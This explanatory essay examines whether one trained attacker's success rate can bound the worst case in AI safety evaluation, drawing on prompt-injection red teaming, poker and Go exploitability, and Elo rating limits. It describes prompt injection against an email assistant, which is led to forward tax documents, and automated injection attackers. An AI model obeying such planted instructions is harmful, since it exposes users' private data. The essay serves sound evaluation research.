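# Can a trained attacker stand in for the worst case in AI safety evaluation?

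## What does a test against one trained attacker claim?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. The attacker can be a person, a stored list of hostile inputs, or a second AI program trained to defeat the first. Trained attackers are now routine. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, companies and academic groups commonly run an automated attacker against a model and then retrain the model on the attacks that worked. Evaluators also run these attackers against a system, count the successful attacks, and report the count as evidence about safety.

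A test in which a trained attacker succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts measures that one attacker. The claim that no attacker can do much better than 2 percent is broader, because it covers every attacker, including those that no one has built yet. Researchers working on game-playing programs, image classifiers and language models have all faced the gap between such a result and the broader claim, and the vocabulary for discussing it comes from all three fields.

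### An assistant that reads email

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks an AI assistant to summarize their unread email. One message contains text telling the assistant to forward the person's tax documents to an outside address, and the assistant does so. This is a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions placed in text that a language model reads. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the model was trained to refuse.

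The assistant here is the system under test. Papers on games usually call it the victim, and papers on language models call it the defender or the target. The attacker is any person or program that tries to make the assistant fail.

How badly the assistant might fail depends on who is allowed to attack it. An attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's parameters, and no defence would survive that. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker class is the set of all attackers that a safety claim is meant to cover, defined by their access, knowledge, allowed actions and budget. For the email assistant, the class might be everyone who can send the owner a message, cannot see the model's parameters, and can try out a hundred drafts on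 a copy of the assistant first.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar specification for an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The attacker may alter one tool response, such as a search result or an email, or a few unimportant files. It typically sees the user's latest message and can query the target model a limited number of times. It may not touch privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the assistant.

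With the class fixed, some notation helps. Write *H*(*a*) for the expected harm when attacker *a* meets the system under test, and *A* for the attacker class. The worst case is

*W* = the maximum of *H*(*a*) over all *a* in *A*.

The attacker that reaches this maximum is called the best response to the system. "Best" here means best for the attacker, and a different system would have a different best response.

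### Policies, rewards and a frozen opponent

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it can perceive. It can be a small lookup table or a large neural network, and it can include chance, so that the same situation can lead to different actions, each with a set probability.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the goal as the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards from the first step to the last:

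*V*(π) = E[*R*₀ + *R*₁ + … + *R*ₜ].

Because the sum runs over the whole episode, an agent can learn to take a step that earns nothing now and pays off later.

For the email assistant, the attacker would be a language model, and its action would be to write a message. *PISmith* (2026) trains attackers of this kind with a reward of 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 if it does not. *Learning to Inject* (2026) has a similar setup, where the attack text might be in the body of an email, but its reward also depends on whether the agent completes the user's original task. An attacker that begins with crude commands will get mostly zeros, but occasionally an attempt works, and training shifts the policy toward it. OpenAI says it chose reinforcement learning partly because a harmful task such as making a bank transfer can take the assistant many steps, and the attacker may find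 out only at the end whether the attack succeeded.

A contest between two parties is normally harder to learn than this, because the right move for each depends on what the other will do, and both may be changing. Evaluators remove the difficulty by freezing the system under test. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the argument for simulated sports. They start from a two-player game in which the next state of the world depends on the current state, the attacker's action and the victim's action. The victim draws its action from a policy that no longer changes. From the attacker's side, the victim's replies have therefore become part of the surroundings, like gravity or the roll of a die:

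next state = *T*(state, attacker's action, victim's action) becomes next state = *T*′(state, attacker's action).

The remaining problem is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning, so the standard algorithms apply. The attacker does not need access to the victim's internals. Gleave and colleagues let their attacker observe only the victim's actions.

"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the term "adversarial policy" for an attacker trained to make one particular system fail using only the moves available to any participant. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot edit its camera images. The paper argues that training against a fixed victim is also realistic, because operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it. A test result therefore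 applies to one version of the system. If the developer retrains the system, the attacker faces a new learning problem.

An attacker trained in this way learns one opponent's mistakes, which is different from learning to play well. In noughts and crosses, a player that assumes a perfect opponent will avoid every position from which it could lose, but a player trained against one particular opponent will seek out such a position if that opponent always blunders there.

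*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) connects the training set-up to the theory. Freezing a player creates a single-agent problem, and the optimal policy in that problem is the best response to the frozen player. An attacker found by training or search that is meant to come close to that policy is an approximate best response. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the natural baseline is the result that perfect play would secure, and a system's exploitability is how far below that baseline it falls against its best response. For example, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every round to paper, while a perfect player breaks even on average, so the exploitability of always playing rock is one point per round. An email assistant has no agreed equivalent of perfect play, and evaluators of language models generally report a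 success rate instead.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker makes the system fail. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of fifty test inboxes and succeeds 25 times across twenty inboxes, the rate is 5 percent counted by attempts and 40 percent counted by inboxes with at least one success. Wallace and colleagues count by scenario in their account of how an attacker improves with more queries.

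*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repetition alone can change an attack's success rate. A harmful request that gets through 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries, so a success rate reported without the number of tries is close to meaningless. Even a well-defined rate leaves out how much damage each success did. It equals expected harm only when every success counts as equally bad, and an attacker who rarely succeeds but empties a bank account may be more dangerous than one who often succeeds but does little damage.

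Chouldechova and colleagues treat the observed failure rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on which goals the attackers pursue, how often each goal comes up, and the conditions under which they work. The rate is a distributional result, meaning that it is averaged over the situations that one particular attacker produces. If the trained attacker writes mostly fake invoices, a 2 percent rate describes the assistant's behaviour when it reads mostly fake invoices, and the average may include very few calendar invitations.

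*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) separates three measures for image classifiers: the expected loss on ordinary inputs, the largest loss on any possible input, and the loss on inputs that one chosen adversary generates. For the assistant, these would be its record on the owner's normal mail, on the worst message anyone could send, and on the messages from the evaluator's attacker. Developers publish the record against the evaluator's attacker, but readers mostly want to know how the assistant handles the worst message.

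### Two inferences

Call the trained attacker *t*, so that the test measures *H*(*t*). People draw two different conclusions from that measurement.

The first inference is "our attacker did this much harm, so nobody can do much more". In symbols, it moves from *H*(*t*) to the claim that *W* is about the same size. People seldom state it this directly. They usually report how an attack did and then draw a conclusion about the system. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is an example. It goes from a very low attack success rate that Anthropic reported for one of its models to a possible solution of the whole problem. The headline includes the hedge "may", and the article mentions OpenAI's view that no one may ever fully solve prompt injection.

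The second inference is that because our attacker is strong, weaker opponents will do less. In other words, *H*(*b*) is no greater than *H*(*t*) for any opponent *b* weaker than *t*. Carlini and colleagues made an early version of this argument. They hold that if a powerful adversary deliberately tries to make a system misbehave and fails, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't make it misbehave either. They also hold that a test in which the attacker knows everything about the model covers attackers who know less, but not the reverse. Developers have reasoned similarly in more recent documents. OpenAI says that its internal attacker can read the target's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot, and that this raises the odds of staying ahead of them. Wallace and colleagues write that one of their tests "inflates the attack success rates compared to real attackers", because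 it leaves out safeguards that surround the deployed model.

If *t* were the exact best response, both inferences would hold for every opponent in the class, since none of them could do more harm than *t*. But trained attackers are approximations, so the definitions guarantee only that *W* is at least *H*(*t*), which gives no upper limit on *W*. The second inference is weaker than the first, and can hold even if a stronger attacker than *t* exists, as long as everyone weaker than *t* does less harm. Whether they do depends on what "weaker" means, because an opponent with less skill, knowledge or money doesn't necessarily do less damage to this particular system.

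### Why evaluators train an attacker at all

Trying every possibility would find the worst case, but there can be too many to try. Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at around 10¹⁶⁰, and computing an exact best response requires a pass through the full tree of possible games. Uesato and colleagues note that the computation needed for a complete search of a classifier's inputs can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The set of possible emails is also too large to search completely.

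Random testing takes little effort but misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing any difference. An attacker that searches for the failure might find it quickly, and people who attack a deployed system will not choose their inputs at random.

Stored collections of attacks have a different defect. They are static, meaning that they are fixed in advance and replayed without regard to the system under test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, object that many evaluations of language-model defences reuse published lists of prompts that worked on earlier models. Developers can also train on such lists, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a model can quickly overfit to the patterns in a limited collection while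 staying vulnerable to new attacks. Nasr and colleagues want evaluations to use adaptive attacks, which are designed or trained against the specific system and its defences. Skilled people can produce these, but large-scale human testing is expensive and people differ in ability, whereas a trained attacker can adapt to the system and run overnight.

### Finding failures and certifying their absence

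These are good reasons to train an attacker, and they are strongest when the purpose is to find things to fix. One email that makes the assistant forward tax documents proves that such emails exist, even if the attacker that wrote it is not very good. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. Wallace and colleagues use their attacker for both purposes, and note that humans may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not cover.

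To certify a model as robust, the defender has to show that no attack in the class works. Carlini and colleagues call this a "negative goal". A list of failed attacks, however long, doesn't meet it because the list doesn't cover every attack. Nasr and colleagues note that cryptographers meet this standard by defining security against every attacker within a stated limit on computation. A trained attacker is only one member of the class, so when it finds no failures, the system may be sound or the search may have been poor. To tell these apart, Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have detected failures if the model had them.

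We cannot answer that question from the success rate, which would be zero in either case. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed an AI assistant that had withstood some 6,000 attempts to subvert it. He accepted that recent models' training appears to make such attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying a system in which a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

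## What does one attacker's score say about the worst case?

The harm done by any one attacker *t* in the attacker class is a lower bound on the worst case, so *H*(*t*) ≤ *W*. This holds however the evaluator obtained *t*. A more skilled attacker gives a higher lower bound, but no single attacker's score gives an upper bound. The lower bound can fail if *t* is outside the class. For example, if *t* can read the assistant's private reasoning and the attackers in the class cannot, its score may be higher than anything they could achieve.

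Several things can separate the number in an evaluator's report from *W*. The attacker is usually a neural network with a fixed menu of actions, and some attacks in the class may lie beyond anything it can express. A network that writes only email text will never send a calendar invitation, however long it trains. The harm that the evaluator misses for this reason is the representation gap. Training can also stop at an attacker that is worse than the best one the network could express, which leaves a search gap. Finally, the evaluator runs a limited number of trials, so chance moves the observed rate away from the attacker's true rate. With *m* for the best attacker that the network can express and *Ĥ*(*t*) for the observed harm,

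*W* − *Ĥ*(*t*) = [*W* − *H*(*m*)] + [*H*(*m*) − *H*(*t*)] + [*H*(*t*) − *Ĥ*(*t*)],

where the brackets hold the representation gap, the search gap and the sampling error, in that order. The two gaps are never negative. Sampling error can be, and after a lucky run the observed harm can even exceed *W*.

Suppose there are only four ways to attack the email assistant, which succeed in 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent of attempts, and every success does the same harm. The worst case is 60 percent, because mixing the strategies only averages their success rates. Training finds the 10 percent strategy, and the evaluator, who has never seen the 60 percent one, tests it in 200 trials and counts 20 successes. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 15 percent.

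That interval is correct, but it covers only chance variation in the 200 trials. With 2,000 successes in 20,000 trials, it would narrow to roughly 9.6 to 10.4 percent, and the evaluator would be more confident in a number that is still 50 points too low. Those 50 points are a search gap if the network could have written the better attack, and a representation gap if it could not. The test data would look the same in both cases, but longer training could help only with a search gap.

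Nobody knows the worst-case figure for an email assistant, the equivalent of the 60 percent. Researchers can compute the worst case in some games, so they can check how far short of it an attacker falls.

### Exploitability and NashConv

Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let π₁ and π₂ be the players' policies, *u*₁ and *u*₂ their expected winnings, and *b*(π₂) player 1's best response to π₂. If player 1 switched to that best response while player 2 stayed put, player 1 would gain

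δ₁ = *u*₁(*b*(π₂), π₂) − *u*₁(π₁, π₂),

and δ₂ is the same quantity for player 2. Timbers and colleagues define

NashConv = δ₁ + δ₂ and exploitability = NashConv / 2.

Both are zero at a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching alone. Because *u*₁ and *u*₂ cancel when both players keep their current policies, the sum simplifies to

NashConv = *u*₁(*b*(π₂), π₂) + *u*₂(π₁, *b*(π₁)).

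NashConv is the total won by two best responses, one attacking from each seat. If the players alternate seats, exploitability is the average amount a worst-case opponent wins per game.

In two-player Texas hold'em, one player must bet a "big blind" before the deal and the other must bet half as much. A player who always folds loses the whole big blind in one seat and half of it in the other. In thousandths of a big blind, the unit poker researchers use, those losses are 1,000 and 500. NashConv is their sum, 1,500, and exploitability is their average, 750. However, *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses both names for the sum, so readers comparing results have to check which quantity each paper reports.

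### Computing the best response exactly

A game tree has a branch for every possible deal and every possible move. A program finds the best response to a frozen player by working back from the ends of the game. At each ending, it multiplies the payoff by the probability that the deck and the frozen player's choices would lead there. Where the deck or the frozen player moves, it adds up the values of the branches, and where the attacker moves, it keeps the most valuable branch. The value at the root is the best response's expected winnings.

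Because the attacker can't see the other player's cards, it has to act the same way in all situations it can't tell apart, which together form an information set. The program therefore adds up the values across the whole set before it picks a move. If it picked a move separately for each situation, it would compute the winnings of an attacker who can see the other player's cards.

This procedure visits every state of the game once, which is already too slow for limit hold'em, the version with fixed bet sizes. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, and Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, calculated that one pass would take ten years on a computer that handles three billion states a second. They instead used a smaller tree containing only what an onlooker who saw no private cards would know. At each point in that tree,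 the program handles all of a player's possible hands together, up to 1,326, and looks up the frozen player's strategy once instead of once per hand. With further savings, such as treating interchangeable suits as one, the computation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

The exact worst-case losses were far larger than the losses in ordinary matches. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in a 2010 poker competition, won about 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a program called Hyperborean and about 9 from one called PULPO. Johanson and colleagues found that a best response would win 135 from Hyperborean and 399 from PULPO. Rockhopper's winnings are valid lower bounds on these losses, but each is about 2 percent of the exact value. Rockhopper is an especially weak attacker because nobody had trained it to attack these opponents.

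Exact computation has since become fast for games of moderate size. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released code that does it for five games with millions of information sets each. One is a version of the bluffing game Liar's Dice, and the others are versions of noughts and crosses and of the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's pieces. Each computation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses that code for one of its games and describes how to apply the method to a neural network. The evaluator queries the network at every information set in the real game, records its outputs in a table, and computes best responses to the table. The search covers every legal way to play, without sampling.

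Exact values can also reveal damage that match results would miss. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write and improve game-playing programs, which were selected by how much they won against fixed opponents, in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They then computed exact exploitability in three small games. One of the evolved modules guesses an opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions. Adding it raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a worst-case opponent can corrupt the guesses by acting deceptively.

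None of this works for no-limit hold'em, which allows bets of any size and has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, or for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ according to Timbers and colleagues. A computer that examined a trillion decision points every second for a billion years would get through fewer than 10²⁹. Researchers therefore use different methods for larger games. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact exploitability for two small poker games, but for larger games it reports the winnings of a new attacker trained for 10,000 updates against the frozen player. Both kinds of number can be called "exploitability", but only the exact ones give an upper limit on what an opponent could win.

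### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed an attacker for no-limit hold'em that needs little compute. The attacker is called local best response because it looks only one action ahead. It needs access to the opponent's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand, but it never sees the opponent's cards. It plays a hand as follows.

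1. At the deal, it gives equal probability to every hand the opponent could hold.
2. After each action by the opponent, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the opponent would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives exact probabilities.
3. When its own turn comes, it estimates the value of each action on its menu. It assumes that the opponent may fold at once, and that otherwise nobody bets again before the cards go face up.
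4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action is worth more than zero.

For a raise of *a* chips, the estimate in step 3 is

*U*(*a*) = *f* · *P* + (1 − *f*) · [*w* · (*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*) · (*c* + *a*)].

Here *P* is the pot, *c* is the number of chips needed to call, *f* is the chance that the opponent folds, and *w* is the chance of beating the hands that would not fold. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and there is nothing to call. If the attacker bets 10, the opponent folds 40 percent of the time, and the attacker wins half of the remaining showdowns. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10) = 7 chips. Checking, with an even chance of winning the pot, is worth 5, so the attacker bets.

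The attacker's average winnings over many hands estimate a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability, because the attacker takes only legal poker actions. The best three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind of each other in their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested two of them, along with two older programs, and showed with 97.5 percent confidence that each one loses more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to its best response, over four times the 750 it would lose by always folding.

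The attacker's winnings depended heavily on its settings. The table shows how much it won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, against two programs. One is Slumbot, which came second in 2016. The other is an experimental program that distinguishes every possible hand but plans for only four actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything). In rounds not listed, the attacker only checked or called.

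| Attacker's menu | Betting rounds in which it chose | Against Slumbot | Against the four-action program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | 1–4 | 522 | −424 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, everything | 3–4 | 4,020 | −536 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | 1–4 | 763 | 1,607 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | 3–4 | 3,763 | 2,403 |

Against Slumbot, local best response won more with a menu of two bet sizes than with 56, and it won about five times as much when it had to stay passive for the first two rounds as when it could bet from the start. Extra options can't hurt the best possible attacker, which can ignore them, but local best response is greedy. It bets heavily as soon as the odds favour it, before the later cards are out, and scares the opponent into folding while the pot is still small. The extra options narrowed the representation gap but widened the search gap by more.

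The same effect appears against a player that always calls, for which the best response is known. That response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it gains about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response gained 34 when it could bet in every round and 49 when it could bet only in the last two.

The results for the four-action program roughly separate the two gaps. Lisý and Bowling computed the exact best response among attackers restricted to the same four actions, and it wins 90. Local best response with those actions lost 536, which leaves a search gap of around 630. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403, so the worst case in the real game is at least 2,300 higher than the exact four-action result. The program treats an unfamiliar bet as the nearest one it knows, and the attacker exploits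 that error. An evaluator who had solved only the restricted game, even exactly, would have reported 90 and called the program nearly unbeatable.

Researchers still use the method. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) applies it to no-limit hold'em with the same four actions. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts it to competitive Pokémon battles. Its agent solves a simplified version of the situation before each move, and within that version an opponent who knows the agent's strategy gains only 0.0004 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper notes that this does not bound what an opponent could gain from anything the simplified version leaves out. The same limitation made the figure of 90 misleading.

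### A learned best response

The assumption that nobody bets again makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network, so that a similar attacker could play other games. The network uses what the attacker can observe to suggest promising moves and predict the final result.

Before each move, the attacker runs simulated games. It computes the exact probabilities of the opponent's hidden information, as local best response does, and draws one possibility at random. It then plays forward from there, using the frozen policy for the opponent's moves and dividing its own choices between moves that have done well and moves it has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the attacker stops and uses the network's prediction of the outcome to update its estimate of each move that led there. It bases its actual move on how often the simulations chose each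 option. Training then adjusts the network to predict how the real games ended and to suggest the moves that the search preferred, so later searches start from better guesses.

Timbers and colleagues validated this attacker by running it against opponents whose true exploitability was known. It recovered 98 percent of the true exploitability of a player that acts at random in Leduc poker. The range was 94.9 to 99.9 percent for players that roughly approximate perfect play in small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the board game Scotland Yard.

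In limit hold'em, the better attacker depended on the opponent. Against a player that always calls, the learned attacker won 2,270 out of a NashConv of 2,330, or 97 percent, while the much simpler local best response won 2,310, or 99 percent. Local best response does well here because its assumption about future betting fits a player that only calls. Against a player that acts at random, local best response recovered 65 percent and the learned attacker 90 percent. Someone who had only the local-best-response score for the random player could not have known that it was about a third below the exact value.

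These percentages come from simple opponents or small games, because those are the cases with exact answers. They do not show what share an attacker recovers elsewhere. Writing about training methods, Rudolph and colleagues make the related point that small games reward precise play in a few recurring situations, whereas large games require good play in a vast number of situations the player has never met.

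In the large games, the learned attacker's scores varied as much as those of local best response. Against a reproduction of Slumbot, it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That is more than local best response won when it could bet at any time, but less than a third of the 4,020 that local best response, with hand-set restrictions on when it could bet, won from the original Slumbot. Both numbers are lower bounds on what a worst-case attacker could win, so the higher one is the sensible estimate, though the true value could be higher still. The learned attacker is the more general method and ran on more than a hundred specialised processors, but it missed most of a weakness that a short program with a crude rule of thumb could exploit.

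Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against two Go programs modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program. The attacker won roughly 20 percent of its games against one and 40 percent against the other. The program that lost less often to the attacker was the weaker of the two in direct play, winning only 23 percent of their games, and the researchers concluded that it was less exploitable. But each win rate is only a lower bound on exploitability, so the two rates cannot establish which program is less exploitable. The same study shows that these bounds were loose. The attacker's win rate reached around 90 percent when the team first trained it against a handicapped opponent, which looked ahead with a single simulation per move, and then raised the number in stages to 800. The opponent at full strength was as good as before, so the improvement came entirely from the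 attacker finding weaknesses it had previously missed.

### When the attacker finds nothing

An evaluator might train an attacker of this kind against several checkpoints of a chess program, which are copies saved at different stages of its training. The attacker might learn to exploit an early checkpoint but lose every game against later ones. One possible cause is a missing learning signal. An attacker that loses every game gets the same reward each time, so the rewards provide no basis for reinforcing one way of playing over another.

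The failure would not raise the floor, since exploitability can never be below zero. Uesato and colleagues ask whether the test would have detected a weakness if there was one, and the answer determines how far the failure should shift the evaluator's opinion. Suppose the evaluator initially puts the probability of a serious weakness at 50 percent. The failed attack lowers that probability to 9 percent if the attacker would find such a weakness 90 percent of the time, but only to 47 percent if the attacker would find it 10 percent of the time.

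Success against the early checkpoint would show that the attack code worked and could find some weaknesses, but it would be much weaker evidence that the attacker could find a stronger player's rarer mistakes. Even systems with the same worst case can differ in how quickly an attacker learns to beat them. Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker in Leduc poker against a player that always folds and against a rough approximation of perfect play. The exact exploitabilities were 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to exploit the approximation. If the team had stopped training early, the approximation would have looked safer than the player that always folds.

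*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a real but less extreme decline of this kind for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Attackers averaged a reward of about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of training, and less against later versions. The paper interprets this as Solly becoming harder to exploit. That is true for these attackers, but the paper also notes that an optimal attacker might find better exploits. The decline alone doesn't show whether Solly was losing its weaknesses or whether the remaining ones were harder for attackers to learn to exploit.

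In the imagined chess case, the evaluator could say that this attacker, with this amount of training, found no way to exploit the later checkpoints. To learn more, the evaluator could copy the Go curriculum by starting with the checkpoint the attacker can already beat, then training the same attacker network against slightly stronger ones. The attacker would still win some of those games, which would restore the learning signal. In Go, that kind of change took an attacker from losing most of its games to winning about nine in ten.

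## Does a weaker opponent always do less harm?

Most people who attack an email assistant will have less skill and money than an AI company's trained attacker, *t*. If they all did less harm than *t*, the score from testing with *t* would put an upper limit on the harm from most opponents the assistant will meet.

"Weaker" can mean four things. An opponent may have less general skill, as a less capable language model would. It may have less computing power, so that it tries ten drafts of an email where *t* tries a hundred. It may have less access or fewer allowed actions, such as no view of the assistant's private reasoning. Or it may have succeeded less often against other systems. An opponent can be weaker in one sense but not in another. For example, a fraudster with a cheap laptop may know a trick that *t* never found.

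### When the inference holds

Suppose an evaluator knows that *t* is within ε of the best response, so that *H*(*t*) is at least *W* − ε. Then for every attacker *b* in the class,

*H*(*b*) ≤ *W* ≤ *H*(*t*) + ε.

If *t* succeeds in 10 percent of attempts and ε is 2 percentage points, no opponent in the class, including any kind of weaker one, succeeds in more than 12 percent. Finding ε is hard because nobody knows *W* for an email assistant.

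If one class of attackers contains another, as when it has more access, its worst case is at least as bad because it includes the smaller class's best attacker. But the rule applies only to the best attacker in each class, which training may not find. Suppose the best attacker that can see the assistant's private reasoning succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the best one that can't see it succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the evaluator trains an attacker that can see the reasoning but it reaches only 10 percent, an outsider who can't see it could still succeed three times as often. Similarly, the poker attacker won more with two bet sizes than with 56.

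Extra access seems to help attackers in practice. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, describe an attacker made of sixteen language-model agents that share notes and compare their best drafts. In each of 100 test scenarios, the agents try to make a target model take an action unrelated to the user's request. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 39 scenarios if it could see the target's reasoning and 27 if it could not. Against the more capable Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded in 8 with that access and none without it. Against each of the other two targets, seeing the reasoning added only two successes.

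More computing power can't lower an attacker's score if the attacker only continues the same search and the score counts scenarios with at least one success, because an attack that worked within 50 queries still counts after 150. Wallace and colleagues found clear gains from extra queries, both for an attacker that revised its drafts and for one that kept sampling new ones. Comparisons between different attackers are less predictable. *SIRAJ* (2025) reports that, against GPT-5, an attacker trained with three rounds per attack gained more from additional rounds than DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, did. An attacker's size is also an unreliable guide to its strength. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that jailbreak much larger models.

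### A worse record, a greater danger

An attacker's record against other systems gives no such guarantee. The table shows how often each of two imaginary attackers succeeds against three email assistants, as a percentage of attempts.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 90 | 80 | 5 | 58 |
| Attacker B | 20 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

B succeeds twelve times as often as A against system 3, perhaps because A writes convincing fake invoices, which the system filters out, and B hides its instructions in calendar invitations. A team testing system 3 might choose A because of its record, measure a 5 percent success rate, and wrongly assume that B would succeed even less often.

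*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a condition under which averages fully explain a table like this: each score must equal the attacker's skill minus the system's difficulty. The gap between two attackers would then be the same against every system. A leads B by 70 points against systems 1 and 2 but trails by 55 against system 3, so this table doesn't meet the condition. The ranking by average also depends on the choice of tests. B would have the higher average if the team ran more than 56 percent of its tests on system 3 and split the rest equally between the other two.

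Similar reversals occur in real experiments. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested controllers for four simulated robots against attackers that slightly falsify the robots' sensor readings. They describe PA-AD as the strongest attack currently available, and on three of the robots it did the most damage to every controller. On the fourth, a one-legged robot called Hopper, an older attack called SA-RL did more damage to three of the four controllers. One of those three earned an average reward of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL. Liu and colleagues note that SA-RL can struggle when it has many values to choose. Hopper has only 11 sensor readings, the fewest of the four robots, which may explain why SA-RL did well there.

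### Why a single rating hides cycles

When contestants play each other, the same problem can produce a cycle. A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player a single number. If two players have ratings *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

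*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*₂ − *r*₁)/400)).

In the Elo system, the winner of each game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Since the odds depend only on the difference in ratings, they multiply. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Elo can't represent a cycle, in which A is favoured over B, B over C, and C over A, because A's rating can't be both above and below C's.

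Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from Go. One version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which used a value network to judge positions, won 70 percent of its games against a version that used a policy network to suggest moves. The policy-network version won every game against another program, Zen, and Zen won 60 percent of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings, giving the policy-network version a 59 percent chance of beating the value-network version, and the value-network version a 58 percent chance of beating Zen.

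More games don't necessarily fix this. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) that if the true odds don't multiply in this way, the final ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. Their method of proof yields a simple example, a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors in which the favourite in each pairing wins 75 percent of the time. If rock and paper each play only against scissors, rock ends up with the highest rating and paper with the lowest. Elo then gives rock a 90 percent chance against paper, but the true figure is 25 percent. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) finds a similar effect in simple averages for a variant of the game, where scissors gets the top rating if most opponents play close to paper.

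Ratings can put two players in the wrong order even without a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies a case in which the first of three players narrowly beats the other two, and the second easily beats the third. For example, the first might win 55 percent of its games against each opponent, and the second might win 95 percent against the third. If every pair plays equally often, the second wins more games overall and gets the higher rating, even though it usually loses to the first.

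### Do cycles disappear at the top?

A rating would be more useful if cycles became rare among strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that this happens in the games people play for enjoyment. It describes each game as a spinning top, in which height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling among strategies at that level. The top is narrow at both ends, because very bad strategies lose to almost everything and near-perfect players have few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit. It is wide in the middle, where there are many styles, each good against some and bad against others.

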